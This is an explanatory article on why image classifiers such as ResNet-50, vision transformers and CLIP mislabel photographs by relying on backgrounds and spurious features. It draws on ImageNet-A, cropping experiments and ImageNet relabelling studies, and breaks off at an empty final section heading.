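# Why image classifiers rely on unexpected features and ignore salient objects

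## How an image classifier turns a picture into a confident label

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a score between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the program's confidence. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but they also make mistakes that a person would not. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard network's scores for a photograph of a lynx standing in view on a wooden bridge. The top label was "park bench", with a score of 0.728, while "lynx" scored 0.0007.

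The lynx is the picture's salient object, the one a person would name first when asked what the picture shows. Explaining the error means finding which properties of the picture produced the label and why training left the network dependent on them instead of on the animal. Both explanations start with the arithmetic that turns the picture into a label.

### From pixels to logits

The usual example of a classifier is ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN) that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of 147 weights (7 by 7 pixels in three colours). The network places a filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter two pixels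 and repeats. A filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right half gives a large sum where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and a sum near zero on blank sky. The sums from all positions form a feature map, a coarse chart of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of the layer before, and the network sets negative values to zero along the way. Filters in later layers can therefore respond to combinations of simpler patterns, such as edges that form a texture, or textures and curves that form something like an ear or a row of slats. The maps become smaller and more numerous through the network, and ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 of them, each 7 by 7. A feature is any property of an image that a network can detect and use, such as a colour, an edge, a texture or an object part, even if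 people have no word for it.

Next the network averages each map over its 49 positions. This leaves 2,048 numbers, the penultimate layer, which is all that the final step has to go on. Each class has its own list of 2,048 weights. The network multiplies the numbers by the weights and adds up the results, and the total is the class's logit, its raw score. Leaving out a small constant per class, the logit of class $c$ is

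$$z_c=\sum_k w_{c,k}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\right)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}\left(\sum_k w_{c,k}\,f_k(x,y)\right)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of map $k$ at one position and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The right-hand side is the same sum in a different order, and *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used it to trace a class score back to regions of the image. Read this way, a logit is the average of 49 local scores, one for each cell of the grid. No cell gets extra weight for containing the main object.

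Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lynx fills 7 cells, each with a local score of 35 for "lynx". Planks fill the other 42 cells, each with a local score of 7 for "park bench", and all other scores are zero. The logit for "lynx" is then 245/49 = 5, and the logit for "park bench" is 294/49 = 6. Each lynx cell scores five times as high as each plank cell, but "park bench" gets the higher logit because the planks fill six times as many cells. Real networks don't separate objects this cleanly, because each of the 49 cells depends on a wide area of the photograph, and a cell "on" the lynx also carries information about the bridge. But the averaging step discards position completely, so shuffling the 49 cells would leave every logit the same.

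### Softmax and confidence

The last step turns logits into probabilities with a formula named softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each class's logit, which makes every score positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the scores sum to one. For three classes with logits 6, 3 and 1, the exponentials are about 403.43, 20.09 and 2.72. They add up to about 426.23, so the probabilities are 94.65%, 4.71% and 0.64%. Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class, here 94.65%.

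Now subtract 5 from every logit, which gives 1, −2 and −4. The probabilities do not move at all. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) includes the short proof: adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies the top of the fraction and each term at the bottom by $e^a$, and the factor cancels. What remains is the difference between logits, since for any two classes

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=e^{\,z_i-z_j}$$

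So confidence measures a class's lead over the other classes, not how much evidence the picture contains for that class. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes softmax as one of a family of output layers that compute positive class scores and then normalise them. Normalising discards the total of those scores. The ratio of about a thousand between "park bench" and "lynx" corresponds to a gap of about 7 between their logits. That gap and the two probabilities would be the same whether the network's lynx features responded strongly and its bench features more strongly still, or neither responded much.

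Softmax also cannot express "none of these". *To Softmax, or not to Softmax* (2022) points out that the outputs always sum to one, so a model cannot have zero confidence in every class at once. If a photograph shows something outside the model's list of classes, softmax still divides the full 100% among the classes on the list.

Multiplying all the logits by the same number, unlike adding the same number to them, changes the probabilities. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying them by a factor above one keeps the same top class and never lowers its confidence. Doubling logits of 6, 3 and 1 raises the top probability from 94.65% to about 99.7%. Changing an image's contrast can have a similar effect. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) shows how VGG-16, an older CNN, classified one ImageNet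 photograph at three scalings of its pixel values. The confidence was 0.879 at 0.7 times the original values, 0.925 at the original values and 0.969 at 1.3 times, although the objects in the scene stayed the same. For this reason among others, a confidence of 0.9 need not mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer (ViT), which classifies images without sliding filters over them. A ViT cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. At every layer, self-attention lets each patch draw information from all the others, however far apart they are. An extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch, the class token, collects information in the same way, and the logits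 are computed from its final state. A CNN is designed to favor nearby pixels and treat every position identically, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the paper's ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but training on 14 million to 300 million images closed the gap.

Unlike a ResNet, CLIP lets the user supply the candidate labels as text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained one network to encode images and another to encode text, using 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. The networks learned to match each image in a batch of 32,768 to its own text, and each text to its image. To classify an image, a user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a lynx." CLIP compares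 the image's encoding with each sentence's by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers), multiplies by a learned scale factor and applies softmax. The encoded sentences serve the same role as the class weights in a ResNet (see also *Generative Models*, 2026). The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, about the same as the original ResNet-50.

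The same softmax arithmetic applies to both. CLIP amplifies small differences even more, because its scale factor can be as high as 100. At 100, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 3 in logits, which makes one label about twenty times as probable as the other. The confidence also depends on which other candidate sentences the user supplied.

### What the training loss measures

The standard version of ImageNet that researchers use for training and testing has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues searched the web for each class name and paid online workers to check whether each result contained the object (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Every photograph has one label, so "park bench" on a training image means that several people agreed there was a park bench somewhere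 in it.

Training starts from random weights. The network computes its probabilities for a batch of photographs, and a formula named cross-entropy turns them into a penalty, or loss. For one photograph with correct label $y$ the loss is

$$L=-\ln p_y$$

If the correct class is the one at 94.65%, the loss is 0.055. If it is the one at 4.71%, the loss is 3.055. Gradient descent, the training procedure, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. For the final layer the shift has a simple form:

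$$\Delta w_{c,k}\;\propto\;(t_c-p_c)\,a_k$$

Here $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and $a_k$ is the average of feature map $k$ over the picture. Each feature active in the picture gains weight towards the correct class and loses weight towards the others, in proportion to its activity.

Consider a training photograph of a bench on a lawn beside a gravel path. The features that respond to slats, to grass and to gravel all gain weight towards "park bench" at this step. Grass also turns up in photographs with other labels, and those push its weight for "park bench" back down. Over millions of such steps a feature keeps a positive weight for a class, roughly speaking, if it accompanies that label more often than it accompanies the others. (Only roughly, because features overlap and the earlier layers change at the same time.)

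The loss contains the probability of the correct label but no term for the image region that should justify it. A network that reaches $p_y=0.95$ from the bench gets the same loss as one that reaches it from the lawn. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the collection with the lynx photograph, notes that classifiers "are taught to associate entire images with an object class". It reports that classifiers associated wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Much of the image is left for such associations, since by Russakovsky and colleagues' figures an object in the average ImageNet category covers 35.8% of the image area.

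The organisers of the ImageNet challenge knew about the problem early. In 2011 they added a task in which programs also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether algorithms had learned the object's appearance "rather than its image context". Workers drew boxes on 523,966 training photographs, but the ordinary classification loss does not use them. CLIP's captions do not show where the object is either, although a caption can name a concept directly, whereas a classifier has to infer it from examples. Radford and colleagues observe that one image usually contains many visual concepts. A learner may assume the label refers to the primary object, but "there is no guarantee" that it does.

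### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is part of the object that the label names, such as a lynx's tufted ears or a bench's armrest. A spurious feature tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, like the lawn around a bench. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists backgrounds, secondary objects and texture among the typical cases. Texture fits the definition less neatly because it can belong to the object. A lynx's spotted coat is a core feature, but a network that relied on the coat alone could mislabel a spotted rug as a lynx.

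A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test images but fails when a spurious correlation no longer holds. Good test scores make shortcuts hard to notice. The ImageNet test photographs come from the same kind of web search as the training photographs, so benches stand on lawns in both sets, and a rule that uses lawns to recognize benches scores well on both.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the correlation exists in the world and is not an accident of data collection. It is spurious only because the user wants the model to classify by the bird itself. If the user wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the water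 would be the relevant feature and the shape of the beak the spurious one, even with the same images and labels. ImageNet contains both kinds of task, since most of its classes are objects but some, such as "valley", are scenery.

Some correlations come from the way people collected the data. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. They point out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, so they reject definitions that treat spurious features as less reliable predictors of the label, such as Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class. The objection seems right. If every waterbird picture had the signature and no landbird picture did, "has the signature" and "is a waterbird" would fit the training labels equally well, and no analysis of those labels could show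 which rule the user had meant.

The lynx photograph is a harder case than the signature. The network may have responded to the planks of the bridge because they resemble wooden slats, a core feature of "park bench". It may instead have responded to the kind of scenery where benches usually stand, which is a spurious feature. The label and the 0.728 score are equally consistent with both explanations.

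## Photographs in which a visible object loses to its surroundings

The photograph of the lynx on the bridge belongs to ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues picked because a standard network mislabels them. The surroundings are an obvious possible cause of such errors. Two research groups have tested this in the most direct way, by cutting the surroundings away and running the network again.

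### Choosing photographs by their errors

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that mistakes would be egregious, such as labelling a Persian cat "candle", rather than minor, such as confusing two breeds of terrier. They left out classes that overlap, like "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that are often backdrops, like "valley". Then they downloaded photographs that users had tagged with the names of the chosen classes on iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites.

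The researchers first filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, each of which classified ten crops of every photograph (five positions, plus the mirror image of each). They removed a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the true class a confidence above 15%. Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were common, so the researchers drew up a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then went through the shortlist by hand and kept clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

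The dragonfly search began with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs.

A collection made this way can show what kinds of error exist, but not how common they are. The cap hides even their relative frequencies, because a confusion that occurred 500 times gets the same number of places on the shortlist as one that occurred 15 times. The first filtering step gives a crude failure rate, since both networks failed on about 11% of the dragonfly photographs. But that figure may include blurred pictures, tiny insects and wrong user tags, which the students removed only later.

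Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, and ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. They had not used this network to filter the images, so the errors are not specific to the two networks they did use. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A still left it below 2% on the remaining 20%, and pre-training on about 14 million labelled images raised the score only to 11.41%.

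After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of failure, of which reliance on the background was only one. Some networks labelled thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider. Others seemed to depend too much on colour or texture. Across different frames of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

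### Heat on the wrong part of the picture

Li and colleagues suspected that the background caused more of the classifiers' errors. They noticed that photographs in ImageNet-A tend to have smaller objects, more clutter and less usual settings than ordinary ImageNet pictures. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on a shore or hang in the air.

In one study, ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, correctly labelled 6 of 100 ImageNet-A photographs drawn at random. The researchers examined the other 94 with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions that raised a class's score. In about 70% of these errors, the regions highlighted for the predicted label did not overlap the object at all.

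In a photograph of a stingray, the network gave "volcano" a confidence of 0.878 and "stingray" 0.03, and the Grad-CAM heatmap for "volcano" highlighted the surroundings. In the lynx photograph, the heatmap for "park bench" highlighted the wooden bridge. For a garter snake beside some stones, the network gave "stone wall" 0.322 and "garter snake" 0.0005. When Li and colleagues generated heatmaps for the true labels of the stingray and snake photographs, those heatmaps highlighted the animals. In both pictures, the network apparently found some evidence for the right answer in the animal, but the evidence for another class outweighed it.

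The 70% figure is suggestive, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Li and colleagues judged the overlap by eye, for a single network, and did not report the same count for photographs that the network labels correctly. If the heat often misses the object in those photographs too, misplaced heat does not explain the errors. Heatmaps can also be misleading for other reasons.

### How a strong local response loses an average

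The averaging step at the end of a ResNet makes the proposed explanation plausible, and it also yields a prediction that researchers can test.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small lynx contributes 60 units of evidence for "lynx" at each of 4 positions, while planks contribute 9 units for "park bench" at each of the other 45. The averages are 240/49 = 4.90 for "lynx" and 405/49 = 8.27 for "park bench". If these were the only two labels, softmax would give "park bench" about 97%, even though each lynx position contributes more than six times as much evidence as each plank position.

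If the lynx covers 7 positions instead of 4, its average rises to 8.57, the bench's falls to 7.71, and "lynx" wins with about 70% probability. The network is the same, and only the animal's size has changed. Cutting away the planks favors "lynx" even more, because the average over the original four lynx positions alone is 60 for "lynx" and zero for "park bench".

If averaging is to blame, either removing the background or just enlarging the object should help the same network do better on the same photographs, and Li and colleagues tried both.

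### Giving the network only the object

An object detector is a program that draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Li and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes and then computes class scores from the features inside each one. They built several detectors around existing classifiers and took the class of the most confident box as the photograph's single label. They also asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the labelled object in each photograph, and ran the plain classifiers on the resulting crops.

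| Network | Whole photograph, usual input size | Whole photograph, 800 by 600 pixels | Inside a detector | Hand-cropped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | – | 45.74% | 49.29% |

Every network was more accurate inside a detector. At the same input size, ResNeXt-101's accuracy rose from 7.43% to 22.31%. But Li and colleagues trained the detector with bounding boxes on ImageNet photographs from only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, while the classifier had learned all 1,000 classes without boxes. Some of the 15-point gain could come from the extra supervision or the shorter list of classes rather than from locating the object.

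The EfficientNet-B7 result is less open to this objection. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train a detector around such a large network, so they left the classifier unchanged. They used it to label 20 boxes proposed by another detector and kept the most confident answer. Accuracy still rose by almost 8 points. This gain is probably closer to the effect of location alone, although EfficientNet-B7 is a stronger network with fewer errors left to correct.

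SE-ResNeXt-101 is ResNeXt-101 with an added module that strengthens or weakens whole feature maps according to a summary of the picture. The module roughly doubled the plain classifier's accuracy, from 7.43% to 15.32%, but did not improve the detector. Li and colleagues suggest that the module and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so combining them helps little.

Hand-cropping gave the largest gains, but it both removes the background and enlarges the object, because the crop is resized to the network's usual input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed them to ResNet-50 at close to the size the object had in the full picture. Accuracy was 16.94%. By this measure, about two thirds of the 25.17% came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

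The breakdown by size fits the averaging account fairly well. In 2,140 photographs the object already spanned more than half of the frame, so there was less background to remove. Cropping these at constant size raised accuracy only to 11.92%, compared with 23.77% for the next size down. Among the smallest objects, 868 measured between 14 and 28 pixels along their longer side, less than one cell of the 7 by 7 grid. Accuracy on these was 7.60% with cropping alone and 27.53% when Li and colleagues also doubled the size of the crops.

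The filtering probably explains only a small part of ResNet-50's improvement with cropping. Because the filter had pushed its score to zero, almost any change to the input would have corrected a few labels. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Using this new network of the same design raised accuracy only to 2.17%, far less than cropping did. Hand-cropping also raised accuracy by 11 to 29 points for networks that took no part in the filtering.

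ResNet-50 still misclassified most of the cropped photographs, however. Li and colleagues collected 3,286 of these failures into a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, cropping each picture so that the object filled about as much of it as is normal for its class. Two people trained on the 200 classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these pictures. The best network in the study, a version of EfficientNet-B7, scored 49.57% on the whole set. The remaining errors seem to come from the object itself. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a chameleon in an odd pose "lynx".

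Averaging cannot be the full explanation either. The vision transformers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested have no fixed averaging step, because the class token can weight the patches differently for each picture. The larger of the two still scored only 28.2% on ImageNet-A. A transformer could learn to give the background little weight, but this one does not seem to have learned to do so reliably from ordinary ImageNet training.

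Detectors that draw boxes around objects can still be misled by the objects' surroundings. In 2018 Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted a picture of an elephant into a living-room scene and ran a detector on the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the detector had correctly labelled a person, a chair, a couch and some books in the original scene. With the elephant present, it sometimes labelled the chair as a couch or missed the row of books, even when the elephant was far from them. It labelled the elephant correctly in some trials, labelled it as a sheep or a chair in others, and sometimes missed it altogether.

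Tsotsos's explanation is that the late layers of such a network have "everything connected to everything", so a feature in one place can disturb the output for another. A box drawn on a late feature map therefore includes some information from outside the box. Tsotsos adds that people look again when a scene confuses them, while these networks process it in a single pass. One weakness of the experiment is that the pasted elephant's outline and lighting don't match the room, so the detector may have responded to those mismatches as well as to the elephant's location.

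### Zooming in without knowing the answer

Hand-drawn boxes are imperfect evidence because the volunteers knew what they were supposed to put in the box. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a fixed set of crops instead. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and, at each scale, cut out a 224-pixel square around each of nine points, which makes 324 versions. They counted a photograph as correct if the network labelled at least one version correctly.

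By this count, ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test pictures rises from 75.75% to 96.78%. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, rises from 56.16% to 90.03%. Taesiri and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that image classifiers may have improved over the years largely by getting better at zooming to the right region, and less by better describing what is there.

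The count is very generous, though. Someone who named 324 different classes at random would include the right one for 32.4% of ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so that many guesses would cover them all and score 100%. Taesiri and colleagues report both baselines, and ResNet-50's 66.68% on ImageNet-A looks poor by comparison.

On ImageNet, 96.78% is far above the random-guessing baseline, but that baseline is easy to beat, because different crops of a terrier are likely to be labeled as several similar breeds, one of which may well be right. More importantly, only someone who already knows the correct label can tell which of the 324 crops to use. Taesiri and colleagues also tried methods that don't need the answer. When they took the most confident label from a set of zoomed-in crops, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 73.24%. When they averaged the probabilities from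 the crops, it rose to 77.30%. The better method therefore gained about one and a half of the 21 points that a perfect choice of crop would add.

In a much simpler test that gives cleaner evidence, Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. This method treats all photographs the same way and doesn't require knowing the label. They also tried taking the most confident answer among zoomed-in crops, which had slightly hurt accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, it raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that played no part in the filtering, from 9.64% to 24.69%. Both results are consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that a good share of the errors on ImageNet-A go away when the object takes up more of the input.

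They also expose a weakness of ImageNet-A as a test. Zooming to the centre works only because the objects tend to be there. When Taesiri and colleagues limited crops to one of the nine points, accuracy on ImageNet-A was about 25 percentage points higher at the centre than at the worst of the other eight. The gap was 1 to 5 percentage points on most of the other collections they checked. A network could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by favouring the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognizing unusual objects.

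Unlike the networks trained on ImageNet, CLIP was most accurate on ImageNet-A at the standard scale, and zooming the centre in or out lowered its accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already does something equivalent to zooming internally, so a second zoom only hurts. But they also note that CLIP has difficulty with tightly cropped objects and seems to need some background. Accuracy would fall in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

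### Accuracy today

The best networks now label most of ImageNet-A correctly. The large CLIP model in Taesiri and colleagues' study scored 71.28% on the full photographs. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.6% for PEcore, a CLIP-like model from Meta trained on 5.4 billion images with text, and 90.5% for Google's SigLIP 2. Both scores are about level with the estimate for the graduate students or slightly above it. More than a year later, *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of image encoders on ImageNet and several of its variants, including ImageNet-A. PEcore and SigLIP 2 had the highest averages among the encoders that classify by text.

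Model size and image resolution strongly affect accuracy on ImageNet-A. The smallest PEcore model has about 0.1 billion parameters in its image encoder, takes images 224 pixels wide and scores 62.4%. The largest has 1.9 billion, takes images 448 pixels wide and scores 92.6%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures the gap between them is only 7 points. Li and colleagues had found that enlarging small objects helps, so part of the 30-point gap on ImageNet-A is probably due to the number of pixels. Some of the progress may also come from training on web data from the same sites as the ImageNet-A photographs, a problem Li and colleagues warned about in earlier models.

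Results also depend on how a model produces its labels. PEcore and SigLIP 2 can classify an image by comparing it with label texts, as CLIP does. Researchers can also freeze a network and use ImageNet's labelled pictures to train a linear classifier, a single layer of class weights, on its features. In August 2025, these classifiers scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A with PEcore's features and 86.9% with those of DINOv3, which learned from images without text.

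| Model | ImageNet, text labels | ImageNet, linear classifier | ImageNet-A, text labels | ImageNet-A, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore (largest) | 85.4% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 85.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 (largest) | – | 88.4% | – | 86.9% |

For PEcore and SigLIP 2, training a final layer on ImageNet raised scores by about 4 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and lowered them by 4 to 6 points on ImageNet-A. The figures come from different teams with somewhat different test procedures, so the comparison is loose. Still, one would expect this pattern if the final layer learns from ImageNet's labels to use features that usually accompany an object, which helps on typical pictures and hurts on those in ImageNet-A.

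Taesiri and colleagues gathered 10,980 images that the large CLIP model had mislabelled in all 324 crops. The best network they tested on them, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.00%. They gave the language model GPT-3.5 the true and predicted labels for that network's errors and asked it to sort them. It classed 39.4% as confusions between related classes, such as a bucket labelled "barrel", and 60.6% as confusions between unrelated ones, such as a llama labelled "plectrum". GPT-3.5 received only the label names, so it couldn't check whether the picture also contained a plectrum. The collection contains many errors that no change of framing will fix, although it also mixes photographs with sketches and artificially degraded images, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% of its labels are wrong.

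*Stranger Things* (2026) measures the influence of surroundings directly by comparing accuracy on objects among their typical neighbours with accuracy on the same kinds of object among unusual neighbours. A linear classifier on a smaller DINOv3 model did 23.9 points worse when the neighbours were unusual. For the two earlier generations of DINO, which learned from fewer images, the gaps were 19.3 and 21.5 points. Training on more images, at least of the kind these models used, seems to have slightly increased the dependence on typical neighbours.

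The researchers then kept DINOv3 frozen and retrained only the linear classifier on an augmented set of training images. The gap shrank from 23.9 to 6.0 points, and accuracy on objects in unusual surroundings was higher than with any other training method they compared. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. DINOv3's features must already have contained enough information to recognize many of the objects that the first classifier got wrong, and most of the gap came from how standard training had weighted those features.

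## Images that a single label cannot describe

An accuracy score counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the photograph's single label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence. All three are ImageNet classes, but the label is "ox", so a network that answers "barn" gets no credit. Perhaps many answers that look irrelevant are reasonable, and the labels are at fault.

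Three situations could produce such answers. A picture may contain several objects that each belong to one of the 1,000 classes. Its label may be wrong, or may name a class that overlaps with another. Or the most prominent thing in the picture may not belong to any of the classes.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's labels are the search terms used to find the pictures, and workers only confirmed that each picture contained the class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the workers never chose between labels and did not know the other classes. The workers were also told to ignore clutter.

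This procedure accepts some labels that look right only in isolation. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Tsipras and colleagues asked workers the same yes-or-no question about other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. ImageNet also has duplicate classes under different names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", so a network can be marked wrong for choosing an equivalent label.

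### Pictures with several listed objects

Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to label each distinct object in 10,000 test photographs and to choose the main object in each. The researchers had first used ten networks to narrow the 1,000 possible labels to a few per photograph. The workers found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 photographs. Networks were over 10 percentage points less accurate on these than on single-object photographs, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object present as correct.

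In most of the extra errors, then, the network's label matched an object in the image. This does not prove that the network recognised that object. A network that outputs "desk" because it has detected a monitor will also be right if the image happens to include a desk.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators draw boxes around listed objects in all 50,000 test photographs. The annotators found more than one class in 33.3% of the photographs, a higher share than in earlier studies, partly because they at first tried to label every visible object, however small. In 668 of the multi-object photographs, they marked at least one object as dominant, meaning that a person notices it immediately. The ten models compared named a dominant object in 71% to 79% of those 668 photographs.

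Training on single labels may teach networks to ignore the salient object. In 650 of Tsipras and colleagues' multi-object photographs, most workers chose a different main object from the labeled one. For instance, a photograph may be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when the military uniform below it is more prominent. Networks predicted the official label for such photographs much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

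Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised everything in these pictures and picked one correct label at random would match the official ImageNet label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the most accurate networks of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. It had apparently learned which of several visible objects the ImageNet label usually refers to, which is useful only for scoring well on ImageNet.

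### How many of the errors were errors

Beyer and colleagues based their new labels, called ReaL, on suggestions from six networks. When all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. They sent the other 24,889 pictures to human raters, five for each task, who judged whether each suggested label applied. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no labels left. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's labels.

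By this measure, ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 75.75% to 82.63%, which removes about a quarter of its apparent errors. A linear classifier on DINOv3's features gains only 2 points. Later relabelling projects also tested multimodal language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes, and Volkov and colleagues relabelled all of them.

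| Model | New labels from | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Beyer and colleagues | 75.75% | 82.63% |
| DINOv3, linear classifier | Beyer and colleagues | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Kisel and colleagues | 76.40% | 82.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Volkov and colleagues | 72.54% | 77.64% |
| EVA-02 | Volkov and colleagues | 91.33% | 91.38% |

The GPT-4o gain is slightly inflated because Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct on the 4.3% of pictures that contain no listed object. Volkov and colleagues exclude such pictures and still find gains of 5 to 6 points for multimodal models.

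EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, gains almost nothing, partly because it makes fewer errors to begin with. It also seems to have learned some of the labels' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues found 2,763 pictures with a single listed object and a wrong original label. EVA-02 gave the corrected label for 35.58% of them and GPT-5.4 for 46.11%, although EVA-02 was 16 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.4 where the original label was right. Overall, the annotators judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures with no listed object.

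The most careful review of individual errors comes from Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*. They tested a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters on about 20,000 pictures for which an earlier project had collected multiple labels. Even with these labels, 676 answers counted as errors, and a panel of five researchers reviewed them all. To check one answer of "taxi", they identified the city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that the car matched that city's taxis. The panel decided that in 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the official label was faulty.

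A review like this can only raise a network's score, because the panel did not look for images where the network's answer matched a wrong label. EVA-02 gained 0.05 points on the complete relabelling, which suggests that such matches can offset most of the errors that reviewers forgive, at least for a network that fits ImageNet's labels closely.

In 64% of the 378 remaining errors, the network confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious correlations. For example, the network labeled a picture of a mouse and a monitor on a desk "desktop computer" although no computer was visible. The panel rated about 40% of the 378 as major errors, which a person who knows the classes would find obviously wrong.

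Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Missing labels for other objects in the picture accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. With all its rules, the program could explain up to 95% of the apparent errors of the best models. Many of these are still real errors, because the rules also cover confusions between similar classes and answers that name an object that often appears with the true one, such as "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains. When several explanations fit, the program assigns the mildest. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had blamed 52 errors on spurious correlations, but the program attributed only 7 of them to that cause, so it probably understates how often networks rely on misleading cues.

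### Objects that have no class

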